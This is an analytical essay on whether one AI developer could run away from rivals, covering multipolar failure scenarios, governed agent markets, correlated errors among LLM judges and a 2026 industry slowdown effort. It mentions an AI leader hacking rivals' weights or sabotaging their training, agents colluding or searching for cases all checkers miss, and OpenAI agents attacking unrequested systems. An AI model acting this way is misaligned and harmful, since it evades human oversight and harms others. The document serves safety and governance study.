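In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge argues that a world of many comparable systems is more likely than a runaway leader. A leader can run away only if its doubling time is much shorter than its lead. Training a successor takes three to six months, so a company with a six-month lead completes only one or two cycles before the others begin. Older arguments for a runaway leader assumed that AI would think at the speed of a computer chip and improve itself within hours. But language models write at most a few thousand tokens a second, and their developers still have to wait for chips and power stations.

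Millidge leans only weakly towards this conclusion. A system that could learn new skills without retraining, as people do, might improve much faster. So might the software around a model, which developers can rewrite in a day. The argument's estimate of the returns to research also comes from a period when people did nearly all of the research.

Even a very capable leader would have to turn its intelligence into power before its rivals caught up. Millidge thinks that winning elections or buying up the world's chips would take too long, and that hacking is the most likely quick method. The leader could delete its rivals' weights or, less visibly, plant small errors in their code that spoil every later training run. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* also treats alliances among the weaker systems as a check on any leader that pulls ahead.

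Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are less confident that many systems would survive. Their model compares the time the leader needs to attack with the follower's lag and the time the follower needs to defend itself. In their example, someone who is fairly sure that the lag will be months while attack and defence take days should put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. With a lag of four to seven months, Millidge's case therefore depends on attacks being slow or defence being very good.

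The speed of self-improvement is crucial for Millidge but doesn't matter in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a more capable leader could prepare an attack sooner. Suppose the follower is four months behind, an attack takes nine months to prepare and a defence takes three. The follower's defence is ready after seven months, before the attack. If faster research cuts the attack's preparation to six months while the defence still takes three, the leader wins with the same lag.

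Whether attack or defence is quicker may depend on how much each side spends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, so small budgets favour attack. A defender who can afford to search everything may find nearly all the flaws, which favours defence. AI makes searching cheaper for both. The leading companies can afford to search their own systems thoroughly, but a hospital or a small developer may not.

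A leader also has to disable every serious rival, so the lag that matters most is the shortest one, between the companies at the front. A lead of several months over Moonshot would be of little use against an equally capable OpenAI or Google.

### What would settle it

The most useful measurement would be how long each doubling of software efficiency takes, adjusted for growth in research compute. If the doublings keep getting shorter as AI does more of the work, the case for a runaway leader becomes much stronger. Cotra observes that simply extrapolating from METR's result, with each acceleration producing the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. If the pace doubles once and then levels off, Millidge's view looks more plausible.

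It would also help to know whether followers are falling further behind when unreleased models are counted. Anthropic and OpenAI have published how well their models predict text over time, as part of a discussion about limiting the pace of development, and more companies could do the same. Kaplan warns that this measure ignores reinforcement learning, so it could miss a lead that came from it. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes publishing how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its compute. A leader that was moving chips from serving customers to research would be preparing to rely less on selling answers.

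Three doublings would take a while to observe, however: about 12 months if *r* is 1.2 and about 17 months if it is 0.8, assuming the first takes 4.6 months. METR's estimate of the present speed-up ranges from almost nothing to nearly threefold. With measurements this rough, it could take more than a year to tell whether a lead is growing or shrinking.

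## Oversight of many agents: a failure scenario, two proposals and an incident

If no developer pulls far ahead, capability will stay spread among several owners and many systems. Nobody would rule the rest, but people could still lose control, because competing companies can bring about a result that none of them wants. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described such a scenario in his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

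### The production web

Critch's story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff without them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another. Soon builders, power companies, robot factories and suppliers of raw materials meet all of one another's needs. Critch calls this group, which can run without outside input, a production web.

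Next, one of the companies develops software that does engineering, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years nearly all the human workers have left, with generous retirement packages. Banks are too slow for the companies' deals, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the payment records they need for audits. Everybody enjoys plentiful cheap goods, which makes it almost impossible to show in court that the companies are doing harm.

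The boards can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people depend on the factories for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. The companies keep producing and gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines do not.

No system seizes power at any point. Critch also retells the story with different details, and every version ends the same way. In one version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports from the companies. But countries with looser rules grow faster, so the stricter ones relax theirs or lose influence.

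Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that continues no matter who performs each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. It doesn't matter who walks in front, and if one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up. Repairing or shutting down one company's AI would not stop the production web, because a competitor would take over its role. Critch therefore wants to reduce competitive pressure as well as make each system safer.

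The least convincing step is when the companies stop serving their owners. An AI manager that did what its shareholders wanted would not use up the air they breathe. In the story, the software's real goals come from training on whatever made businesses productive in the early days. So the disaster partly depends on an ordinary failure to make AI do what its owners want, repeated in many companies at once. Competition could explain why nobody corrects the failure, since a board that insists on approving every deal will lose business to one that does not.

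How much business the careful company loses depends on how much checking its AI's decisions slows its growth. Suppose it starts out the same size as a careless company, and checking cuts its growth from 12 to 10 per cent a year. After 30 years the careless company is 1.7 times as large, and both are still in business. If checking cuts growth from 30 to 10 per cent, the careless company ends up 150 times as large. In a review below Critch's essay, a reader adds that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and that customers may object to automation. A law could also require every company to check its AI, so that careful ones are not at a disadvantage, though the version of the scenario with competing countries shows how such a law might fail.

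### Gradual disempowerment and the replies

The story explains less about why voters and governments would let all this happen. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people influence the economy and the state visibly, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and less visibly, by being needed. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of national output and consumer spending about 70 per cent, so the economy consists largely of people working for other people. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate.

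If AI takes over this work, a government can more easily ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and so depend less on their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the influence that lets the state restrain companies, or public opinion restrain both, can just as easily do harm. A company that profits from replacing its workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and then replace more workers. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less and less say in decisions, and in the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Either outcome could happen without any AI seeking power, so making each system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent it.

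The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people would lose their wages but not their property. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers. Governments can also tax AI wages heavily. The likely result is a few very rich people, which is bad for everyone else but leaves some humans in charge. The dozens of people who control the leading governments and AI companies would have strong reasons to protect their position, and truthful AI could warn them of threats to it.

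All this assumes that AI is aligned, meaning that it does what its owners intend. On that assumption, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates everyone losing power as about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a disaster caused by misaligned AI. This is one person's rough guess.

The reply works best when there are few owners. The essay's own attempt at a convincing case for gradual disempowerment describes about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting models for customers. A dozen leaders might agree to slow down, but hundreds of competing firms would find it much harder. As the number of owners grows, the greater danger shifts from owners keeping power for themselves to nobody being able to stop a race.

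Some people hope that giving everyone a personal AI that works only for them would solve the problem. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* objects that companies and states pursue goals too. In its example, people hold 60 per cent of the world's power to act, and companies and states hold 20 per cent each. Personal AI would make people more powerful, but companies and states have much larger budgets to buy their own AI, so people's share could still fall.

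Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each feedback makes matters worse and nobody seriously resists. Yet people react to what they expect as well as to what has happened. For example, depositors who fear that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička thinks that the prospect of very advanced AI could set off major conflict before the AI arrives. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but the people who resist might still lose. In one version of the production web, people ask their governments to shut the companies down, and the governments find that this would take a civil war.

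### The case for many systems as a safeguard

Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, which funds research on AI safety, argues that the dangers of a world with one dominant AI have had too little attention. If a single organisation controlled the most capable system, one theft or one bad decision could affect everybody. With many systems, each could check the others. Duettmann wants more people to explore a world with many systems, though she does not insist that it is more likely or better.

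The model for these mutual checks comes from computer security. An operating system core called seL4 gives each program access only to the parts of the machine it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one program cannot easily reach the rest. Systems built on it withstood an attack exercise run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. But the programs stay apart because they all depend on the same small core, which researchers have mathematically proved can isolate them. The AI industry has no such core, and whoever supplied one would have a good deal of power.

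Duettmann's other argument is about how knowledge is scattered among many people. A developer's own testers often miss faults that the public finds after release, because a large number of users will try things no tester thought of. Similarly, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, often beat individual forecasters because each participant can add something the others don't know. Duettmann suggests that AI forecasters could take part in such markets around the clock.

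Many independent parties can also get stuck in the kind of race that Critch describes. Duettmann hopes that personal AI agents would make it easier to agree on something better. They could find partners, negotiate terms and inspect one another's code to check that each will do what it agrees to. The inspection would be difficult with present models, because nobody can reliably predict a large model's behaviour from its weights.

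Both arguments are much weaker if the systems are copies of one model, because copies share blind spots.

### A governed market for agents

Tomašev and colleagues think people could govern a group of agents more easily than a single powerful machine, because agents' dealings with one another are easier to observe than the reasoning inside a model. Like Drexler, they think general ability may first come from many systems working together. They call the result a patchwork AGI.

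For example, four agents could produce a financial report together. One searches for news and company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the calculations, and a fourth assigns the work and writes the summary. None of them could produce the report alone. A network of such agents might become able to do nearly everything without anybody noticing, since no developer would have built or tested it as a whole. Better software for coordinating agents could make this happen suddenly.

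Tomašev and colleagues want such agents to trade in a market with strict rules. Their proposal builds on *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which classifies these markets by whether somebody designed them and by how freely they exchange money and information with the outside world. If nobody intervenes, agents will trade in the ordinary economy. Tomašev and colleagues instead propose a designed market with controls on what leaves it.

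Suppose a hospital's purchasing agent orders syringes from a supplier's agent. Each agent has an unforgeable identity tied to a legal owner, and a registered role that limits what it can do, so the purchasing agent can read stock levels but not patients' files. The supplier's agent deposits a bond. A contract written in code releases the payment only when the order passes its checks, and a tamper-proof log records every step. If trading surges, an automatic circuit breaker slows or stops it until somebody finds the cause.

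These market rules are one of four layers of protection. Each agent must also pass safety tests before it enters, and authorised overseers must be able to shut it down. Human overseers and monitoring software watch for collusion and for groups of agents whose abilities are growing quickly. Finally, law, insurance and international agreements hold the agents' owners responsible for harm.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it assumes |
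|---|---|---|
| Guarded exits | Agents affect the outside world only through monitored channels, and people approve important actions | The people can keep up, and agents cannot manipulate them |
| Identity | Every agent has an identity tied to its legal owner | Few capable agents trade outside the market |
| Bonds | An agent loses its deposit if it causes harm | Somebody detects the harm, and the deposit is larger than the gain |
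| AI judges | A separate model decides whether work meets the contract | The judge does not share the worker's blind spots |
| Taxes on side effects | An agent pays for costs it imposes on others, such as filling a shared database with duplicates | Somebody can measure those costs |
| Circuit breakers | Trading slows or stops when signs of risk pass a secret limit | Dangerous activity looks unusual, and agents cannot work out the limit |
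| Safety certificates | Certified agents can charge more, which pays for their extra checks | The tests find unsafe behaviour, and customers care about it |
| Limits on concentration | Owners or groups that gather too much computing power face taxes and inspections | Regulators can tell which agents belong together |

The first assumption in the table is already doubtful. A person who spends a minute on each approval gets through 480 in an eight-hour day. A market with a million important actions a day would need more than 2,000 approvers, who would have little time to think. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a capable system might overwhelm its human checkers or manipulate them.

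Bonds depend heavily on detection. If an agent can gain *G* by cheating, and the judge catches it with probability *p*, a bond *B* deters cheating only if

*pB* > *G*.

If a supplier's agent could gain $1,000 by sending faulty syringes and the judge catches half of such cases, the bond must exceed $2,000 to deter it. If the judge shares a blind spot with the agent and catches only one case in 20, the bond must exceed $20,000, which honest suppliers would have to deposit too.

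Limits on concentration work only if regulators can recognise when many agents are acting as one party, as they did in the summer 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rule that limits each agent separately would miss such a group. Agents may not need to communicate to act together. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high just by watching the market.

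The market also needs a central authority to issue identities, hold bonds and halt trading. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take control of it. One party would then control every agent in the system, even though the system was intended to keep power spread out.

### Judges and routers

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a simpler approach called expert orchestration. Separate judge models rate thousands of existing models on qualities such as accuracy, legality and bias. A router uses these ratings, the price and speed of each model, and the user's preferences to choose a model for each question. It can learn in advance which models suit which questions or, at a higher cost, send a question to several models and have the judges pick the best answer. If a hospital asked about the law on patient consent, the router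 could show that it was using a legal model trained on recent cases.

Specialists have a safety advantage because developers can repair one without disturbing the rest of the system, whereas fixing one fault in a general model often causes another. Small developers would also find it easier to reach customers, most of whom now take every question to the same chatbot. Six of the ten people who wrote *Beyond Monoliths* work at Martian, a company that builds model routers, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

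The proposal spreads work among many models, but it gives the router's owner a lot of influence. Thousands of developers might compete to supply models while one company decided which got any customers. If that company also sold models, it could favour its own. Public ratings would make this easier to detect, and customers could respond by changing routers if they were able to.

Quirke and colleagues base their confidence in the judges partly on a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If jurors vote independently and each is right more than half the time, a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the right verdict. Three jurors who are each right 80 per cent of the time will reach a correct majority 90 per cent of the time, and nine such jurors will do so 98 per cent of the time. Voting together helps much less when jurors tend to make the same mistakes.

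### Whether separate models make separate mistakes

Tomašev and colleagues also rely on independence, since they expect their four layers to give robust protection provided that the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. But language models do several of the jobs in those layers, and measurements suggest that the models' failures are quite strongly correlated.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On another set, which more of the models had answered, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Some agreement above chance is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting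 than others and people would often agree on them too. But whatever the reason, a second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

Buying models from different companies reduces shared mistakes less than one might hope. After adjusting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their mistakes only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they had different developers and designs, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

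When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underrated more accurate models, because it sometimes marked their right answers wrong. In expert orchestration, a router that relied on such ratings would send too little work to the best models.

Shared judgements can also lead every employer to reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If every employer had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 per cent would have got no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so error does not account for the whole difference.

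In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), a panel of nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had given. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. On two similar tests, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

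Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With nine judges and the measured correlation of 0.391, *n* is about 2.2. At that correlation, *n* cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6, no matter how many judges are added. Cleverer ways of combining the votes made little difference.

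The models in this test date from 2024 and 2025. Many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" are reasonable readings that most people did not share. The correlation might be lower on questions with clear answers. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a different kind of task, choosing the better of two replies.

### A panel of three checkers

Suppose a hospital has three models check every prescription, and any of them can stop it. Each model misses 10 per cent of dangerous prescriptions. If the models' errors are independent, all three miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous prescriptions (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

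Now give their errors the correlation that Kohli measured. A simple way to do this is to assume that in a share *φ* of cases all three models reach the same verdict, and that otherwise they judge independently. If each misses a share *p*, the chance that all three miss a dangerous prescription is

*φp* + (1 − *φ*)*p*³.

With *φ* = 0.391 and *p* = 0.1, this is 0.0391 + 0.0006, or about 40 in 1,000. Adding two models has cut the danger to two-fifths of its original level, not to a hundredth as the hospital thinks. Another standard way of modelling the same correlation gives 27 in 1,000, still far more than the 1 in 1,000 expected if the checkers were independent. By Kohli's formula, the three checkers are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones.

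| Checks on each prescription | Dangerous prescriptions missed, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One model | 100 |
| Three independent models | 1 |
| Three correlated models | 40 |
| Nine correlated models | 39 |
| Three correlated models and an independent check that misses half | 20 |

Adding six more models of the same sort barely reduces the number of misses, while adding a mediocre check of a different kind halves it. For the hospital, that check could be a fixed list of maximum doses or a pharmacist who hasn't seen the models' verdicts. For AI developers, it could be outside evaluators working inside the companies, as long as they don't rely on the same models.

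The calculation assumes that dangerous prescriptions turn up by chance. An agent trying to get something past the checkers could look for cases that all of them miss, and the average error rate would then greatly understate how often they fail. The people in charge might not notice. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* points out that when every agent fails in the same way, an overseer sees several confident systems in agreement. In Kohli's main test, all nine models agreed on 319 pairs of sentences and were wrong on 29 of them.

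Separate owners still provide some protection that these error rates don't measure. A company that owns all three checkers can order them to approve a dangerous action, but no company can do that if each checker has a different owner, even if the models share a blind spot.

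## The 2026 attempt by leading companies to slow down together

In the autumn of 2026 the leading US companies began to discuss developing AI more slowly, and some took small steps towards it. Having several owners protects customers only while those owners decide separately, so if the companies agreed on a pace and kept to it, capability would become centralised, even though each company still owned its models. The episode also tests whether a few leaders can keep to a joint position that any of them could abandon.

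### From September to December

The push to slow down began among staff. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. It said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for it. AI had started to speed up AI research, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack (the Hugging Face incident). The plan has three steps:

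1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

*'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had come out against the idea two days earlier.

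On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

Eleven days later Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Trump called the accord morally binding and thought AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called it only "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, notes that on the same day OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus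 described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a way to measure a shared limit. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, which companies would pass only after showing adequate safeguards. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered Pachocki on 4 December.

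| Date | Text | What it commits anyone to | What it leaves voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay | Anthropic will admit outside evaluators | Any limit on pace, and whether other companies follow |
| 29 September | White House Accord | Six companies promise internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. They will also meet regularly to set standards | All of it, in law. None of the four layers of control limits the pace of development |
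| 22 November | Pachocki's essay | Nothing, though OpenAI published its own measurements | The level of the first limit, and whether to adopt it |
| 30 November | Amodei's second essay | Anthropic delays pretraining by at least six weeks, and waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | Smaller-scale research continues, and the wait is an experiment |
| 30 November | Altman and Brockman's essay | Nothing | The limits, and who checks them |
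| 4 December | Kaplan's reply | Nothing, though Anthropic published its measurements | Which measures to use |

Only Anthropic has made promises that slow anything down, and it can cancel them. OpenAI may already have sacrificed more than Anthropic. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Altman and Brockman as saying that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Their essay names no outsider who verified this.

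### The pay-offs

Suppose two equal companies agree to slow down for a year. Let *g* be what a company gains each month by racing while its rival holds back, and *l* what the rival loses. Each company that races also makes a disaster more likely. Let *h* be the monthly harm that this added risk does to each of the two companies. The table uses invented values, with *g* = 5 and *l* = 8.

| | Company's monthly pay-off | If *h* = 3 | If *h* = 6 |
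|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Company races, rival slows down | *g* − *h* | 2 | −1 |
| Company slows down, rival races | −*l* − *h* | −11 | −14 |
| Both race | −2*h* | −6 | −12 |

When *h* is 3, racing is better whatever the rival does, so both companies race and each gets −6 instead of 0. When *h* is 6, a company does best by copying its rival, so it will keep to the slowdown if it trusts the rival to do the same and race if it doesn't.

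Amodei and Altman both describe the danger as serious, which suggests a high *h*. But *h* includes only the harm to the company, and most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. A company can therefore believe that racing is terrible for the world and still expect to gain from it. Making companies liable for the damage they cause would raise *h*, and Amodei opposes any law that would weaken existing liability.

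Amodei also hopes to reward good behaviour through what Anthropic calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which makes others race too. Amodei concedes part of this, since a company influences others most when it leads, and leading speeds up the whole field.

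Investors have not obviously punished companies for slowing down. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent on the morning it announced the delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, however, and a six-week delay may cost the company very little.

### What embedded evaluators change

Training takes place in private data centres, so a rival might learn of a secret run only when the product appeared. Suppose a company cheats for *d* months of a slowdown planned to last *T* months. Its rival then finds out, and both race for the remaining time. Cheating is worse than keeping the agreement if

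*d*(*g* − *h*) < 2*h*(*T* − *d*),

which simplifies to

*d*/*T* < 2*h*/(*g* + *h*).

With *g* at 5 and *h* at 3, the right-hand side is 0.75, so a company would gain by cheating on a one-year slowdown only if it could hide the cheating for more than nine months. If AI-driven research made a lead much more valuable and raised *g* to 27, the limit would fall to 2.4 months. An evaluator working inside the company could plausibly notice a large training run sooner than that. But if a short lead could be decisive, *g* would be so large that almost no detection would be quick enough.

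Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them much the same access as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI matched the commitment in September. But competitors also need to know what the evaluators find, and Anthropic redacted key evidence from METR's October assessment. A slowdown would need evaluators who were free to tell competitors, or a government, that a company had broken its word, which they could do without revealing how its models work.

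### What open-weight followers change

All six signatories of the Accord are American, while the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese and have promised nothing. If a follower is *L* months behind and keeps its own pace while the leaders drop to a fraction *s* of theirs, it catches up after

*L*/(1 − *s*) months.

If the leaders work at half speed and followers four to seven months behind keep their pace, the followers catch up in 8 to 14 months. Amodei wants to gain "even an extra year or two", and a slowdown long enough to do that would probably use up the lead. But followers also learn from the leaders' methods and their models' answers, so they might slow down too and take longer to catch up.

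A limit on capability would work in a similar way. The leaders would stop at the limit while the followers continued towards it, and the agreement would also need the consent of each follower that reached it. Capability would then be spread among more companies, which would make the next agreement harder.

Amodei proposes to keep restricting chip exports to China while seeking an understanding with its government. Mowshowitz agrees that the US lead is long enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which is longer than any US lead, so he thinks an agreement between states will probably be necessary.

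### What perplexity measures

A shared limit needs a shared measure. OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of text. At each point in a test passage, the model gives every possible next token a probability. The tester takes the logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averages these over the passage and reverses the sign. The result is the loss, the same quantity as in the *Meek Models* formula, and

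perplexity = *e*^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, which it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

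That may be quite close. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about two years and nine months at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change could be a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits it has little test text.

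### Why OpenAI proposed it

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict, and that other techniques mainly put this intelligence to use. New and surprising abilities should therefore follow improvements in prediction, whether people or machines made them. Unlike a limit on how well models predict, a limit on training compute loosens as methods improve, by about sixfold a year on Epoch AI's estimate.

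Pachocki also expects current methods of checking models to become less reliable as the models improve. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal in full. Under it, developers would agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the systems that read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. Altman has presented the idea as a way to carry out the White House Accord, whose signatories agreed to develop standards together.

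### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit by itself, because it leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The Chinese news site Phoenix Tech (2026) reports another of Kaplan's examples, in which GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 on the index, against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3.

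Companies can also game the measure. Kaplan argues that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the reported loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable. In the pay-off model, this lets a company cheat for much longer before its rival finds out. An evaluator would need to see the training process, not just the final number, to have any chance of catching this.

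Kaplan's third objection is that developers under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

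Open-weight models give a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares models that can reason at length and finds that, at any given perplexity, capability has risen about 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, particularly once a limit gave developers more reason to work on improvements other than perplexity.

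Comparing companies is harder still because OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own private code and divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one company's models average 1.2 tokens per word with a loss of 0.90 per token, while another's average 1.8 tokens per word with a loss of 0.60. Both have a loss of 1.08 per word, so they predict the text equally well, but the second looks far closer to a limit of 0.55 per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple limit would look much tighter for Anthropic.

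Measuring loss per character on a text that an evaluator keeps secret would remove most of this difference. It would not help with reinforcement learning, so Kaplan would also track a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitors and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks comparing each company's models with its own earlier ones is good enough to begin with. Such comparisons would show whether a company was speeding up, but not which company had reached a common limit first.

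### How much time the delays buy

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. According to its model, Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff and agents can keep testing ideas while a large training run is delayed, and the run will benefit from whatever they find. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, six weeks of research makes each unit of training compute about 23 per cent more effective.

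Waiting before using a new model for research would matter more, because it would apply to every generation of models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted one of 14 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much such a wait would delay superintelligence.

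| Wait before a new model may help with research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (60-day wait) |

These figures assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress. They are uncertain, and they all come from one model, so the agreement between Lifland and Gould and Bostock is not independent confirmation. But the reasoning is sound. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems. Six waits of 60 days would total 360 days if research stopped each time. But research would continue with the previous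 model, which is only slightly weaker, so most of that time would not be lost.

Häggström calls the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. Lifland would rather halt AI research as soon as possible while trying to negotiate with China, but still sees some value in the wait as practice for a longer one.

The estimates also make Anthropic's delay weaker evidence that leading companies can keep to a commitment. Losing two or three days of progress gives rivals almost no advantage, so a company needs little trust in them to keep such a promise. OpenAI's September pause may be better evidence, and so may Altman's decision to postpone selling shares to the public until the company could make "confident safety decisions", but neither shows what OpenAI would do if it saw Anthropic pulling ahead.

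### Whether the leader should write the rules

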